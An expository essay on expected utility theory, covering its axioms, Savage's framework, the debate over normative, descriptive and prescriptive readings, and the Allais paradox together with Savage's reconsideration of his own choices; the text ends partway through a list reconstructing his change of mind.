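# Expected utility theory as a standard of choice and as a model of behaviour

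## Expected utility theory in outline

Expected utility theory is a theory of choice between options whose results are uncertain. It holds that an agent ranks options by a weighted average of the utilities of their possible results, where a result's utility is a number for how good it is for the agent and its weight is its probability. Economists adopted the theory in the middle of the twentieth century as their standard model of such decisions. Moscati reports in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* (2023) that it remains the main model in finance and game theory, even though experimenters have been accumulating evidence against it since the 1970s. Philosophers have mostly used it as an account of rational choice. Describing how people choose, saying how they should choose, and advising people who want to choose better are different tasks, but all three use the same mathematics.

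### Lotteries and the formula

Economists call an option a lottery when they can describe it by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. A bet on number 5 at European roulette is a lottery with a 1/37 chance of winning. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* also treats an operation that has succeeded in 99 per cent of a million similar cases as a lottery, because the patient can reasonably act as if she knew her own chance of success, even if perhaps nobody can know it. A sure thing is also a lottery, with one outcome of probability 1.

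Suppose that lottery L gives the outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and that a function u assigns a utility to each outcome. The expected utility of L is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ) = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ)

and the agent prefers L to another lottery M exactly when EU(L) is greater than EU(M).

Suppose a person whose utility for money is the square root of the amount, u(x) = √x, can choose between 50 for certain and an even chance of 120 or nothing. The sure 50 has a utility of √50, about 7.07. The gamble has an expected utility of ½√120 + ½√0, about 5.48. She takes the 50, although the gamble pays 60 on average. She would prefer any sure sum above 30 to the gamble, since √30 is also about 5.48.

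This result comes from the shape of the function. Going from nothing to 50 adds 7.07 units of utility, and the next 70 add only 3.88, so the chance of the larger prize cannot make up for the chance of getting nothing. An agent whose utility curve flattens in this way (a concave curve) is averse to risk, meaning that she always prefers the average payoff of a gamble for certain to the gamble itself. With a straight line, u(x) = x, she is indifferent between the two. With a curve that steepens, such as u(x) = x², she seeks risk, and would turn down a sure 60 (utility 3,600) for the even chance of 120 (expected utility 7,200). A single curve can flatten over some ranges and steepen over others. Stefánsson describes how Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used such a curve in 1948 to model people who gamble in casinos and also insure their houses.

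Expected utility theory therefore represents caution only as an attitude to money, or to whatever else the outcomes consist of. It leaves no room for caution about utility itself, since it treats a lottery with an expected utility of 6 as exactly as good as a sure outcome with a utility of 6. Some philosophers object that two people might value every sum of money alike and still differ in their taste for gambling, and the formula has no separate term for that difference.

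The distinction between a sum of money and its value to a person is the oldest part of the theory. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined a very poor man with a ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought it would not be foolish for the man to sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats, though it pays 10,000 on average. He also thought a rich man would be ill-advised to refuse it at that price, so a rule based only on the money could not suit both men. Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. On this assumption, even a fair bet lowers a person's expected utility. If a man with 100 ducats stakes 50 of them on the toss of a coin, he ends with either 50 or 150, which has the same expected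 utility as having √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, for certain.

The rule also dealt with a puzzle he had learned from his cousin Nicolaus. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul 1 ducat if that takes one toss, 2 if it takes two, 4 if it takes three, doubling with each further toss. The average payment is ½ + ½ + ½ + …, which is infinite, yet any reasonable man would sell his place in the game for 20 ducats. With logarithmic utility, the game is worth about 3 ducats to a Paul who owns 10, and about 6 to a Paul who owns 1,000. Another Swiss mathematician, Gabriel Cramer, had solved the puzzle in a letter of 1728 using the square-root function from the example above, and put the value of the game at about 2.9 ducats.

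### The axioms and the theorem

Bernoulli and Cramer started from a utility function that seemed plausible to them and worked out what it implied for choices. The modern theory instead starts from preferences and derives utilities from them. L ≽ M means that the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M, L ≻ M that she strictly prefers L, and L ∼ M that she is indifferent. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N is a lottery that gives her L with probability p and N otherwise. The axioms are conditions on these preferences.

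| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries | L ≽ M or M ≽ L |
| Transitivity | If L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Continuity | If M lies between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M | If L ≻ M ≻ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M for some p with 0 < p < 1 |
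| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged | L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p with 0 < p < 1 |

Each condition matches something in the arithmetic of the formula. Any two numbers can be compared, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so a ranking that follows numbers has to be complete and transitive. Continuity is there because utilities are finite. Suppose someone would accept no chance of death, however small, for the sake of £10. Her preferences violate the axiom, and no finite utility for death could fit them. (Stefánsson's reply is that the same person would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note that she had dropped.)

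Independence holds because the formula is a sum. If two lotteries share a component, the same term appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. Suppose that, in the example above, a coin toss first decides whether the agent gets to choose, and she gets nothing if it lands tails. The sure 50 becomes an even chance of 50, and the gamble becomes a one-in-four chance of 120. Their expected utilities halve to 3.54 and 2.74, so the first option still ranks higher.

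The theorem named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern states that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The cancelling just described, with similar arguments for the other axioms, shows that an agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. To prove the converse, we must construct u, which is short work when there are finitely many outcomes. Let B be the best outcome and W the worst, and suppose the agent prefers B to W. By continuity, every outcome x between them is exactly as good as some mixture that gives B with probability q and W otherwise. Call that q the utility of x, so that B has utility 1 and W has utility 0. Now take any lottery and replace each outcome with its matching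 mixture of B and W. By independence, the new lottery is exactly as good as the original. Its only prizes are B and W, and the total chance of B is Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), the expected utility of the original lottery. Since the agent prefers a larger chance of B to a smaller one (another consequence of independence), she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

This argument folds two stages of chance into one, which assumes that the agent cares only about the final probabilities. Winning £5,000 if a coin lands heads three times running must be as good to her as winning £5,000 if she draws the one yellow ball from an urn of eight. Someone who enjoys the suspense of the three tosses might prefer the coin. Some presentations state this assumption as a fifth axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries. Others build it in by treating a lottery as only a list of final probabilities.

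The construction also gives a way to measure utility. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit, and is indifferent between a banana for certain and a lottery with a 0.75 chance of an apple and a 0.25 chance of a citrus fruit. Then her utility for a banana is three quarters of the way from her utility for a citrus fruit to her utility for an apple. The utilities of the citrus fruit and the apple can be any two numbers, as long as the apple's is higher, because the theorem leaves the zero and the unit of the scale open, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If u represents the agent's preferences, so does a + bu for any number a and any positive b, and no other function does. Squaring u, for instance, can change which gambles it ranks higher. It turns √x into x, which keeps all sure sums in the same order but ranks the gamble on 120 above the sure 50. Whether differences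 in utility also measure how strongly a person prefers one thing to another was disputed in the 1950s, and Mongin (1997), in *Expected Utility Theory*, reports that most economists came to deny that they do.

### Savage's acts and states

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given. This suits roulette but not a football match, where nobody can look up the chance of a red card. Economists, following Frank Knight, call the first kind of situation risk and the second uncertainty. Savage, a statistician, extended the theory to uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

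In place of lotteries Savage put acts. A state of the world settles everything relevant that the agent does not know, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. A commuter might face this choice:

| Act | Road clear | Road jammed | Snow shuts the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Arrive early | Arrive late | Day at home |
| Take the train | Arrive on time | Arrive on time | Day at home |

The table contains no probabilities. Savage derived them, along with utilities, from an agent's preferences among acts. He proved that if her preferences satisfy certain axioms, there are a probability function P and a utility function u such that she ranks each act f by Σ P(s)u(f(s)), where f(s) is the outcome of f in state s.

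Preferences between bets can yield a probability. Suppose the commuter can choose between a bet that pays £10 if the road is clear and one that pays £10 if it is jammed. If she prefers the first, she thinks a clear road is more likely, provided that £10 is worth the same to her in both states, as Savage's axioms require. Comparing her bet on the clear road with bets on longer and longer sequences of coin tosses then narrows the probability of a clear road to a single number. If arriving early has a utility of 10 for her, arriving on time 8 and arriving late 0, she drives when 10P(clear) is greater than 8P(clear) + 8P(jammed), that is, when she thinks a clear road is more than four times as likely as a jammed one.

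The snow dropped out of that calculation because both acts lead to the same result when it snows. Savage's sure-thing principle requires that states in which two acts give the same result not affect the choice between them. If the employer starts to dock a day's pay when it snows, a commuter who preferred driving should still prefer driving. Let fEh be the act that gives the results of f if event E occurs and those of h if it does not. Then fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEk ≽ gEk, for any h and k.

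In a passage that later editors reprinted as *The sure-thing principle*, Savage describes a businessman who is considering buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so he decides to buy. This follows from applying the principle twice. If he starts with a plan to buy whoever wins, changing "buy" to "don't buy" for a Republican victory makes the plan worse, and then making the same change for a Democratic victory makes it worse again.

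The sure-thing principle resembles the independence axiom, and for years theorists hardly distinguished the two. Mongin (2019) stresses in *The Allais paradox* that they are not mathematically equivalent. Independence is about mixing lotteries in stated proportions, so it presupposes probabilities. The sure-thing principle involves only states and outcomes, so Savage could use it to derive probabilities without circularity. Deriving independence from the principle requires the further assumption that two acts are equally good whenever they give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, no matter in which states.

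### From neglect to acceptance

Bernoulli published in Latin, and his paper was not translated into German until 1896 or into English until 1954. Economists took up the idea in the 1870s, and most accepted it, with reservations, until the 1910s. They turned away from it in the 1920s and 1930s, when they came to treat utility as only a ranking of preferences, in which the size of the numbers has no meaning. By the early 1940s the theory had few supporters left. Lengwiler (2008), in *The Origins of Expected Utility Theory*, remarks on how long the field took to grasp the theory's potential. Von Neumann and Morgenstern revived it with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, and above all with the appendix on axioms that they added in 1947. The appendix did not state the independence axiom explicitly, and other writers formulated it over the next few years. With Savage's extension of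 1954, the theory became the dominant model of individual choice in economics, and it remained so until at least the 1990s.

Part of the theorem's appeal was that it replaced claims about utilities, which nobody can observe, with claims about preferences, which show up in choices. But it proves only that two descriptions of a set of preferences are equivalent, which would be true even if nobody had such preferences. Finding out whether people satisfy the axioms takes observation, and the French economist Maurice Allais soon described a common pair of choices that no utility function can fit. Whether people should satisfy them has to be argued separately for each axiom. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann rejected the completeness axiom both as a description and as a standard. He thought it described real life badly, and he could not see why rationality should require a definite preference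 between lotteries that a person will never face.

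## Normative, descriptive and prescriptive claims

Aumann's two objections to completeness are independent. He could have been wrong about how people live and still right that rationality does not require a preference between every two lotteries. Claims about the theory as a whole need to be separated in the same way, because "agents maximise expected utility" may be meant as a normative, descriptive or prescriptive claim.

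As a descriptive claim about how agents do choose, expected utility theory means that the choices of some group of people, over some range of options, fit the expected utility formula to some degree of accuracy. The modest version, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), is that we can describe people as if they attached probabilities and utilities to outcomes. A stronger version adds that they really have such degrees of belief and desire, and that these determine what they choose.

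A normative claim is about how a rational agent should choose. If expected utility theory is read as a normative claim, someone whose preferences do not fit its formula has made a mistake, even if nearly everybody makes the same one. A prescriptive claim is advice meant to help actual people, with their limits, choose better. Read this way, the theory is a recommendation, such as "estimate your probabilities and utilities, and take the option with the highest expected utility", and whoever gives it implies that people who try this will choose better than they otherwise would.

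| Claim | "Agents maximise expected utility" means | What would count against it | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | People's choices fit the formula | Observed choices that do not fit | An argument that people ought to choose differently |
| Normative | A rational agent's preferences fit the formula | An axiom that people reject after careful thought, for reasons that hold up | A count of people who violate an axiom without having thought about it |
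| Prescriptive | People choose better if they try to apply the formula | People who follow the advice choose no better | A proof that an ideal agent would choose by the formula |

The tests are essentially those of Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, who stress that an argument against a model in one role need not count against it in another. Their example is stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize, and a better chance of reaching some. Most theorists think choosing the dominated lottery is plainly irrational, but people sometimes do it. A theory that allows such choices is therefore unsatisfactory as a norm, while one that rules them out is inaccurate as a description. An adviser would look for ways to stop people making them.

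Each test is harder to apply than the table suggests. One stray choice refutes the claim that everybody always maximises expected utility, but economists seldom claim that much. Many use the theory as a first approximation and expect it to describe a whole market better than it describes any one buyer. A person who rejects an axiom after careful thought may be mistaken, as she may be about a step in a proof, so her reasons matter more than her rejection of it. Bell and colleagues favoured the prescriptive advice but admitted that they could not cite a trial in which 50 of 100 people learned the method and then did better than the other 50. They had some favourable laboratory results but did not expect these to convince a sceptic.

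### Morality, welfare and definitions

Magdalena Małecka (2019) notes in *The normative decision theory in economics* that economists also use "normative" to mean roughly "ethical" when they contrast normative with positive economics. The normative claim about expected utility is not ethical, because the axioms restrict how an agent's preferences fit together and leave open what she prefers. Someone can satisfy them while choosing between two poisons for a murder, or violate them by having circular preferences among charities.

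The economist Jacob Marschak (1951) kept the two questions apart in *Why "Should" Statisticians and Businessmen Maximize "Moral Expectation"?* ("Moral expectation" is an old name for expected utility.) One of his examples is Pascal's wager. Pascal took the chances for and against immortality to be equal, thought the gap between eternal bliss and eternal damnation was greater than any advantage a bad life has over a good one on earth, and concluded that it is reasonable to live well. Marschak accepted the equal chances and the valuations without argument. He questioned only the step from "this option has the higher expected utility" to "it is reasonable to choose it", which is a different objection from saying that Pascal valued bliss too highly.

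The normative claim does not imply anything about welfare, meaning how well the agent's life goes. A man who cares more about keeping a vow than about his health can maximise expected utility by fasting until he is ill.

Some philosophers, including Donald Davidson, have argued that satisfying conditions such as transitivity is part of what it is to have preferences. Suppose a woman takes an apple over a banana, a banana over an orange, and an orange over an apple. On the strict form of this view, either we have misunderstood what she is choosing between or she has no preferences among the fruit, so we should not conclude that her preferences are irrational. The axioms are then neither a norm, since nobody with preferences could violate them, nor an ordinary description, since no choice could count against them. A looser form requires only that people mostly satisfy the axioms, which allows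 for mistakes and so lets the axioms serve as a norm.

### From von Neumann and Morgenstern to Bell, Raiffa and Tversky

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not separate normative, descriptive and prescriptive claims. They treated maximising as rational behaviour, which sounds like a standard. Yet Małecka observes that they did not present the axioms as conditions people ought to follow, and they wrote about the completeness axiom as if they were building an empirical model. They found it "very dubious" whether an idealisation of reality that includes this axiom is appropriate or even convenient.

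*Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (Marschak, 1950) made the axioms postulates of rational choice, and utility the quantity whose expectation "the rational man" maximises. This left it unclear whether the theory was normative or descriptive, since an economist may describe a rational man in order to predict what ordinary people will do. Marschak settled the question in the paper with "should" in its title, which he gave at a symposium in Berkeley in the summer of 1950. He explained that the word has the same meaning as in the question of why a builder should calculate a room's floor area by multiplying its length and width, not adding them. People may break such rules, but then we call them unreasonable and keep the rules. Marschak therefore assigned the subject to logic, not psychology, and noted at the end that he had never claimed that people behave reasonably.

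He thought completeness, transitivity and continuity were mild requirements, as was the assumption that the agent is not indifferent among all prospects. Together, his two papers showed that under these conditions his version of the independence axiom is equivalent to the rule of maximising expected utility. The rule is therefore as acceptable as the axiom, and anyone who finds the axiom more obvious has a reason to accept the rule as a normative standard.

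Marschak then answered the objection that adding the same thing to two equally good options can make one of them better. For example, someone may like a country house and a city house equally well but prefer a country house with a car to a city house with a car, because a car is more useful in the country. Marschak replied with two urns. In both, 20 per cent of the tickets are marked "car", and the rest are marked "country house" in one urn and "city house" in the other. A person who draws a car gets no house, so it cannot matter where the car would have been more useful. This objection to the axiom confuses having two things with having a chance of either. The reply would not help an economist who had watched people prefer one urn to the other and wanted to predict their next choice.

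He also tried to show that maximising expected utility gives better results in the long run. He could prove that a maximiser would almost certainly do at least as well as anyone else over a long enough period, but only by assuming that the variance of her utility shrinks to zero as the period grows. He called this assumption "hardly plausible" and conceded that perhaps no plausible assumption would work. His main argument was therefore the appeal of the independence axiom.

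The dates of these papers matter because some historians of economics describe a "normative turn" in the mid-1950s, in which economists began to treat the theory as a standard after Allais presented his awkward examples at a conference in Paris in 1952. Wade Hands has suggested that this may have been an attempt to save a theory that was failing as a description. Marschak cannot have been responding to Allais's examples, which he had not yet seen. Małecka reports that the economist Paul Samuelson, once a fierce critic of the theory as a description, also came to defend it as a norm before the conference. The motive Hands suggests may still explain why the normative reading later became the usual one.

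For decades most writers used only two terms, or used "normative" and "prescriptive" for the same thing, as Mongin still did in 1997. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky distinguished the two words, though they added in a footnote that they were not trying to change common usage. They used "normative" for the study of how ideally rational people, who never feel anxiety or regret and can do any calculation, should think and act. They used "prescriptive" for the question of how real people can choose better without going against what matters to them. One person may need to break a problem into parts and consult experts on each, while another may do best to carry on as before.

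They give the example of a Mr Johnson, who cannot decide between options A and C because they differ in too many ways. His adviser invents an option B such that Johnson can comfortably say he prefers A to B and B to C. If Johnson also thinks his preferences should be transitive, he now has a reason to choose A. This does not describe what he would have done by himself, and no axiom requires anyone to invent options. The adviser should also look for an option D such that Johnson prefers C to D and D to A, to check whether the same method could have led him to choose C.

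### What the word "normative" adds

Richard Thaler said in his 2017 Nobel lecture that economics needs both normative and descriptive theories. Małecka finds that economists mean mainly two things when they call expected utility theory normative, and she thinks neither supports the claim that people ought to choose as the theory requires.

One answer is that the axioms define rational choice. Małecka quotes the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson, who write that anyone who defines rational preference thereby says how one ought rationally to prefer. She disagrees, arguing that a definition of rationality settles which choices are rational, but that the claim that people ought to make those choices is a further one. Philosophers have argued at length about whether that claim is true, and economists, she says, have mostly not taken part.

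The other answer is that people can use the theory as an ideal to guide their choices. Małecka grants this, as Morgenstern did in 1972, but points out that "ought" then means only that people who want to be rational in this sense have to choose this way. A theory of altruistic behaviour would be normative in the same way for people who want to be altruistic. Some authors argue that everybody has a reason to satisfy the axioms, because someone with circular preferences would pay a little for each swap around the circle and end up with what she had at the start, but poorer. According to Małecka, this again shows only that the theory is useful for achieving a goal. She concludes that people can interpret a theory normatively, which is a job for philosophy, but that science has no normative theories.

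Her argument succeeds against the view that the representation theorem, or a definition, can by itself establish what people ought to do. It is less damaging to Marschak. The rule for floor areas is also useful only to people who want to know the floor area, but a builder who adds the length to the width instead of multiplying them is still wrong. Showing that the axioms have as much authority as multiplication would establish everything Marschak claimed. But Allais understood the independence axiom and rejected it, while everyone who understands multiplication accepts it.

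The philosopher Francesco Guala has argued that economists could refute expected utility theory as a norm, which he called normative falsification. On his account, economists had a rough idea of rational choice, and the axioms were an attempt to make it precise. A choice that seems rational on the rough idea, but that no utility function can fit, is then a counterexample. Małecka calls the phrase an oxymoron, on the grounds that falsifying a theory means confronting it with data. But mathematicians and philosophers revise definitions in response to counterexamples without collecting data, and Guala could drop the word "falsification" and keep his account. Małecka also points out, more persuasively, that the test relies on a notion of rationality to which these economists were already committed, so people with a different notion need not accept the counterexamples.

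Małecka also thinks the normative reading has harmed research. Economists who take the theory as their benchmark look for special explanations of choices that depart from it and assume that choices that fit it need none, although the same mental process may produce both.

### A doctor and a frightened patient

On a simpler view, advice needs no term of its own, because it is a norm combined with facts about people. *A re-examination of the normative-descriptive distinction in decision analysis* (1989) counts prescriptive guidelines as one kind of normative rule, along with axioms such as transitivity and general instructions such as "consider alternatives". The psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) had earlier described research on improving decisions as a sort of engineering, which assumes that some ways of reaching a goal are better than others. On this comparison, an adviser, like an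 engineer, needs only a goal and knowledge of the relevant facts.

Suppose a doctor has a patient with lung cancer who is terrified of dying in surgery and wants radiation instead. In a study that Bell and colleagues describe, researchers asked patients with other illnesses, graduate students and physicians to imagine choosing between the two treatments. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation, 70 are alive after a year and 38 after five years. All 100 survive radiation treatment, 79 are alive after a year and 26 after five. When the researchers gave these figures as numbers of survivors, 37 per cent chose radiation, and when they gave them as numbers of deaths, 61 per cent did. Most people who saw that their answers conflicted were willing to change one, but did not know which.

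The normative claim seems clear. A choice between the same two lotteries should not depend on whether a doctor says that 90 of 100 patients live or that 10 die. Descriptively, people's choices do depend on the wording. The prescriptive question is what the doctor should say. Using both wordings may not be neutral either, because people who saw both answered much like those who saw only the deaths.

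To go further, Bell and colleagues suggest that the patient imagine 100 balls, each labelled with one outcome under surgery and one under radiation. The labels can be arranged so that 78 balls have the same outcome under both treatments, and by the sure-thing principle she can ignore those. On the other 22, surgery means death during treatment on 10 balls and at least five years of life on 12. Radiation means death within the first year on 1 ball and death between the first and fifth years on 21. Dying during treatment has a utility of 0 and living at least five years a utility of 1. If she gives 0.4 to living between one and five years and 0.1 to living less than a year, the utilities on the 22 balls add up to 12 for surgery and 8.5 for radiation. If she badly wants to see her daughter graduate next summer, and gives 0.7 to living between one and five years, the total for radiation is 14.8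 and it is the better choice for her.

The patient might reply that knowing what the other treatment would have done would torment her, or that the weeks of dread before the operation are themselves a harm. The axioms do not settle whether this torment and dread belong among the outcomes. As Tversky wrote in 1975, in a passage that Małecka quotes, the axioms are maxims of rational choice only together with an interpretation, which utility theory does not supply. The doctor also needs to know how hard he may push a frightened person, and what to recommend if she cannot put numbers on her wishes.

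The view that advice is a norm plus facts still holds in this case if "norm" covers all these questions. The doctor's advice is itself an act, and he can choose it by asking what patients like her do after being told different things, and which result would be best for her. He then relies on norms about his own conduct and about what counts as good for her, as well as the axioms on her preferences. He cannot persuade her by telling her that the theory is normative. If she asks why she should care about consistency, he has to find a reason she accepts, perhaps that she does not want her treatment to depend on his choice of a word. Małecka's analysis fits this part of the conversation well.

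The separate term "prescriptive" is still useful, because advice can fail even when the norms behind it are sound. Patients who work through the 100 balls may accept every step and still end up more confused than before. That would be a good reason to stop using the method, but not to doubt an axiom. A doctor may help a patient more by telling her to sleep on the decision and then explain both treatments to her sister in her own words.

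## The Allais choices and how Savage revised his own

Maurice Allais's best-known objection to expected utility theory consists of two choices between gambles with large prizes. Allais stated the prizes in French francs, and Savage changed them to dollars when he discussed the example in *The Foundations of Statistics*. The first choice is between Gambles 1 and 2, and the second is between Gambles 3 and 4.

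| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

In 2020 dollars, the prizes would be about ten times as large. Many people choose Gamble 1 because $500,000 is a fortune and they don't want even a small risk of getting nothing. Many of the same people choose Gamble 4 because a 10 per cent chance is nearly as good as an 11 per cent chance and the prize is five times as large. Neither choice alone is a problem for the theory. Gamble 2 pays $695,000 on average, but a person whose utility curve flattens quickly enough will still prefer the sure $500,000.

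### Why no utility function fits

The trouble is in the combination. Write a for the utility of nothing, b for the utility of $500,000 and c for the utility of $2,500,000. If an agent who maximises expected utility prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then

b > 0.10c + 0.89b + 0.01a

and subtracting 0.89b from both sides gives

0.11b > 0.10c + 0.01a.

If she prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then

0.10c + 0.90a > 0.11b + 0.89a

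and subtracting 0.89a from both sides gives

0.10c + 0.01a > 0.11b.

The second and fourth lines contradict each other, whatever numbers a, b and c stand for.

The second line also describes the agent's tastes, since it is equivalent to c − b < 0.1(b − a). A person who takes Gamble 1 values the step from $500,000 to $2,500,000 at less than a tenth of the step from nothing to $500,000, while a person who takes Gamble 4 values it at more than a tenth. Expected utility theory permits either view. Someone with the square-root curve values the first $500,000 at 707 and the next $2,000,000 at 874, so she takes Gambles 2 and 4. Someone whose curve flattens much more sharply takes 1 and 3. Few people choose 2 and 3, which would be as inconsistent as choosing 1 and 4.

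Allais blamed the independence axiom, and writing the gambles as mixtures shows why. Let L be a lottery with ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000 and one chance in eleven of nothing. Gamble 1 is an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and an 89 per cent chance of $500,000. Gamble 2 is an 11 per cent chance of L and the same 89 per cent chance of $500,000. Gambles 3 and 4 are the same as 1 and 2, except that the 89 per cent chance is of nothing. Under the independence axiom, the 89 per cent part does not affect the ranking, so a person who prefers $500,000 to L should choose 1 and 3, and a person who prefers L should choose 2 and 4.

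This argument treats an 11 per cent chance of ten chances in eleven as a plain 10 per cent chance, an assumption called the reduction of compound lotteries. Someone could therefore make the Allais choices while accepting independence and rejecting the reduction. Mongin reports that most decision theorists have still blamed independence, partly because theories that keep the reduction are easier to develop mathematically.

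### Samuelson's coin

If independence were arbitrary, the obvious response would be to drop it, and Paul Samuelson at first took roughly that view of the whole theory. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), he thought the theory was a simple approximation with no special claim to be rational, and he rejected a series of bad arguments that Marschak, Friedman and Savage sent him by letter. A sentence in a 1950 letter from Savage finally persuaded him. Savage wrote that if the consequence of action I is no better than that of action II whatever happens, and is worse in some possible event, "any sane preferer would prefer II to I."

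Samuelson went on to defend the axiom himself, at a conference in Paris and in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (Samuelson, 1952). *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (Starmer, 2004) explains the argument with a coin toss. A woman must choose between two tickets. If the coin lands heads, one ticket gives her lottery q and the other gives her lottery r. If it lands tails, both give her s. Her choice makes no difference if the coin lands tails, so she can ignore that possibility and should choose between the tickets as she would between q and r.

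This reasoning rests on the point Marschak made with his urns, that outcomes which exclude one another cannot complement one another. The coin cannot land both ways, so the woman will never have s together with q or r, and she has no good reason to let s affect how she ranks q and r. Starmer points out that if we accept this, expected utility theory has a claim to be the standard of rational choice under risk, rather than just one of many possible models of attitudes to risk.

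How far Savage's sentence supports the axiom depends on what counts as a consequence. If consequences are final sums of money, the sentence rules out only an action that pays no more than another in every event and less in some, which people who make the Allais choices can accept. To reach independence, we must also count a further lottery, such as q, as the consequence of an event, and assume that the woman ranks q and r before the toss just as she would after it landed heads. Mongin notes that Friedman and Savage confused the weaker condition with the stronger one in 1948, but that Samuelson never did. Allais accepted the weaker condition and disputed the stronger one.

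Savage wrote that the main use of the axioms for him was "to police my own decisions for consistency", and he also hoped that they would let him settle some difficult choices by way of easier ones. He compared them to the principles of logic. A person can learn from logic that three of his beliefs contradict one another and that he must give one up, but not which one, and the axioms are limited in the same way when preferences conflict.

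### Lunch in Paris

Savage presented his axioms at the May 1952 conference where Samuelson spoke. During a lunch break, Allais asked him to respond to the two situations. Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which violated his axioms. Historians think it unlikely that the example had circulated before that conversation.

In an account published in 1954, Savage wrote that he had immediately stated the two preferences and still felt "an intuitive attraction" to them, but had since come to look at the situations in another way. He expected many of his readers to share his first reaction, and thought that almost everybody would react similarly to some variant of the example. In a popular version of the story, which The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage* describes as a legend, Allais instead interrupts Savage during a talk, and Savage admits his mistake on the spot.

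Savage thought that someone who has tentatively accepted a normative theory must conscientiously study the situations in which it seems to lead him astray, and decide in each by reflection whether to keep his first impression or accept what the theory implies. He added that "deduction will typically be of little relevance." The algebra had shown him that he could not keep both his preferences and his theory, but he still had to choose between them.

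### A hundred tickets and a car radio

Savage imagined a lottery with 100 tickets that would give exactly the chances Allais had specified.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage reasoned that if one of tickets 12 to 100 were drawn, his choice of gamble would make no difference in either situation. He therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, where Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Both choices then depended on whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He thought everyone should agree that the choices depend on this question, but he treated the answer as a matter of "purely personal taste". He would rather have the gift,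 so he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, as he had at lunch, and Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, which reversed what he had told Allais.

Savage thought that by revising his choice he had "corrected an error". He granted that in one important sense preferences, being entirely subjective, cannot be in error, but he thought that in a subtler sense they can. He gave the example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to order it with a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. The man then reflects that if he already owned the car, he certainly would not spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and he realises that he has made an error.

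The radio costs the same either way. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) traces the radio case and the Allais choices to the same habit of mind. An extra $93.85 looks small next to a bill of over two thousand dollars but large next to spending nothing. The difference between an 89 and a 90 per cent chance of getting nothing likewise looks small, while the difference between no chance and a 1 per cent chance looks large. Allais's wording of the second situation draws attention to the 89 and the 90, while the ticket table draws attention to ticket 1, where Gamble 3 pays $500,000 and Gamble 4 pays nothing.

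This explains convincingly why people waver, but Savage never explained why the man's second thought about the radio was the correct one. The man could equally have concluded that he is too stingy about small purchases when he considers them one at a time, and that being in a showroom helps him overcome this. Dietrich and colleagues observe that economists often appeal to this opposite intuition, that people are too sensitive to small sums, to explain why people in experiments turn down favourable small gambles.

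### Reasoning to a new preference

The philosopher John Broome argued in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) that most writers on rationality do not explain how people change a preference by thinking about it. They describe what rationality requires and assume that a person who believes it can reason her way to complying. One obstacle Broome saw is that believing I am required to prefer Gamble 3 does not make me prefer it, much as believing I ought to enjoy opera does not make me enjoy it. Another is that reasoning starts from attitudes a person has and produces a new one, by a rule that seems right to her. It can add a preference but cannot remove one, and consistency often requires her to give one up.

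Dietrich and colleagues went through Savage's few sentences with these obstacles in mind and reconstructed his change of mind in four stages:

1. Savage brings two preferences with him from lunch, for Gamble 1 over 2 and for Gamble 4 over 3. Both were spontaneous reactions to the way Allais had presented the gambles.
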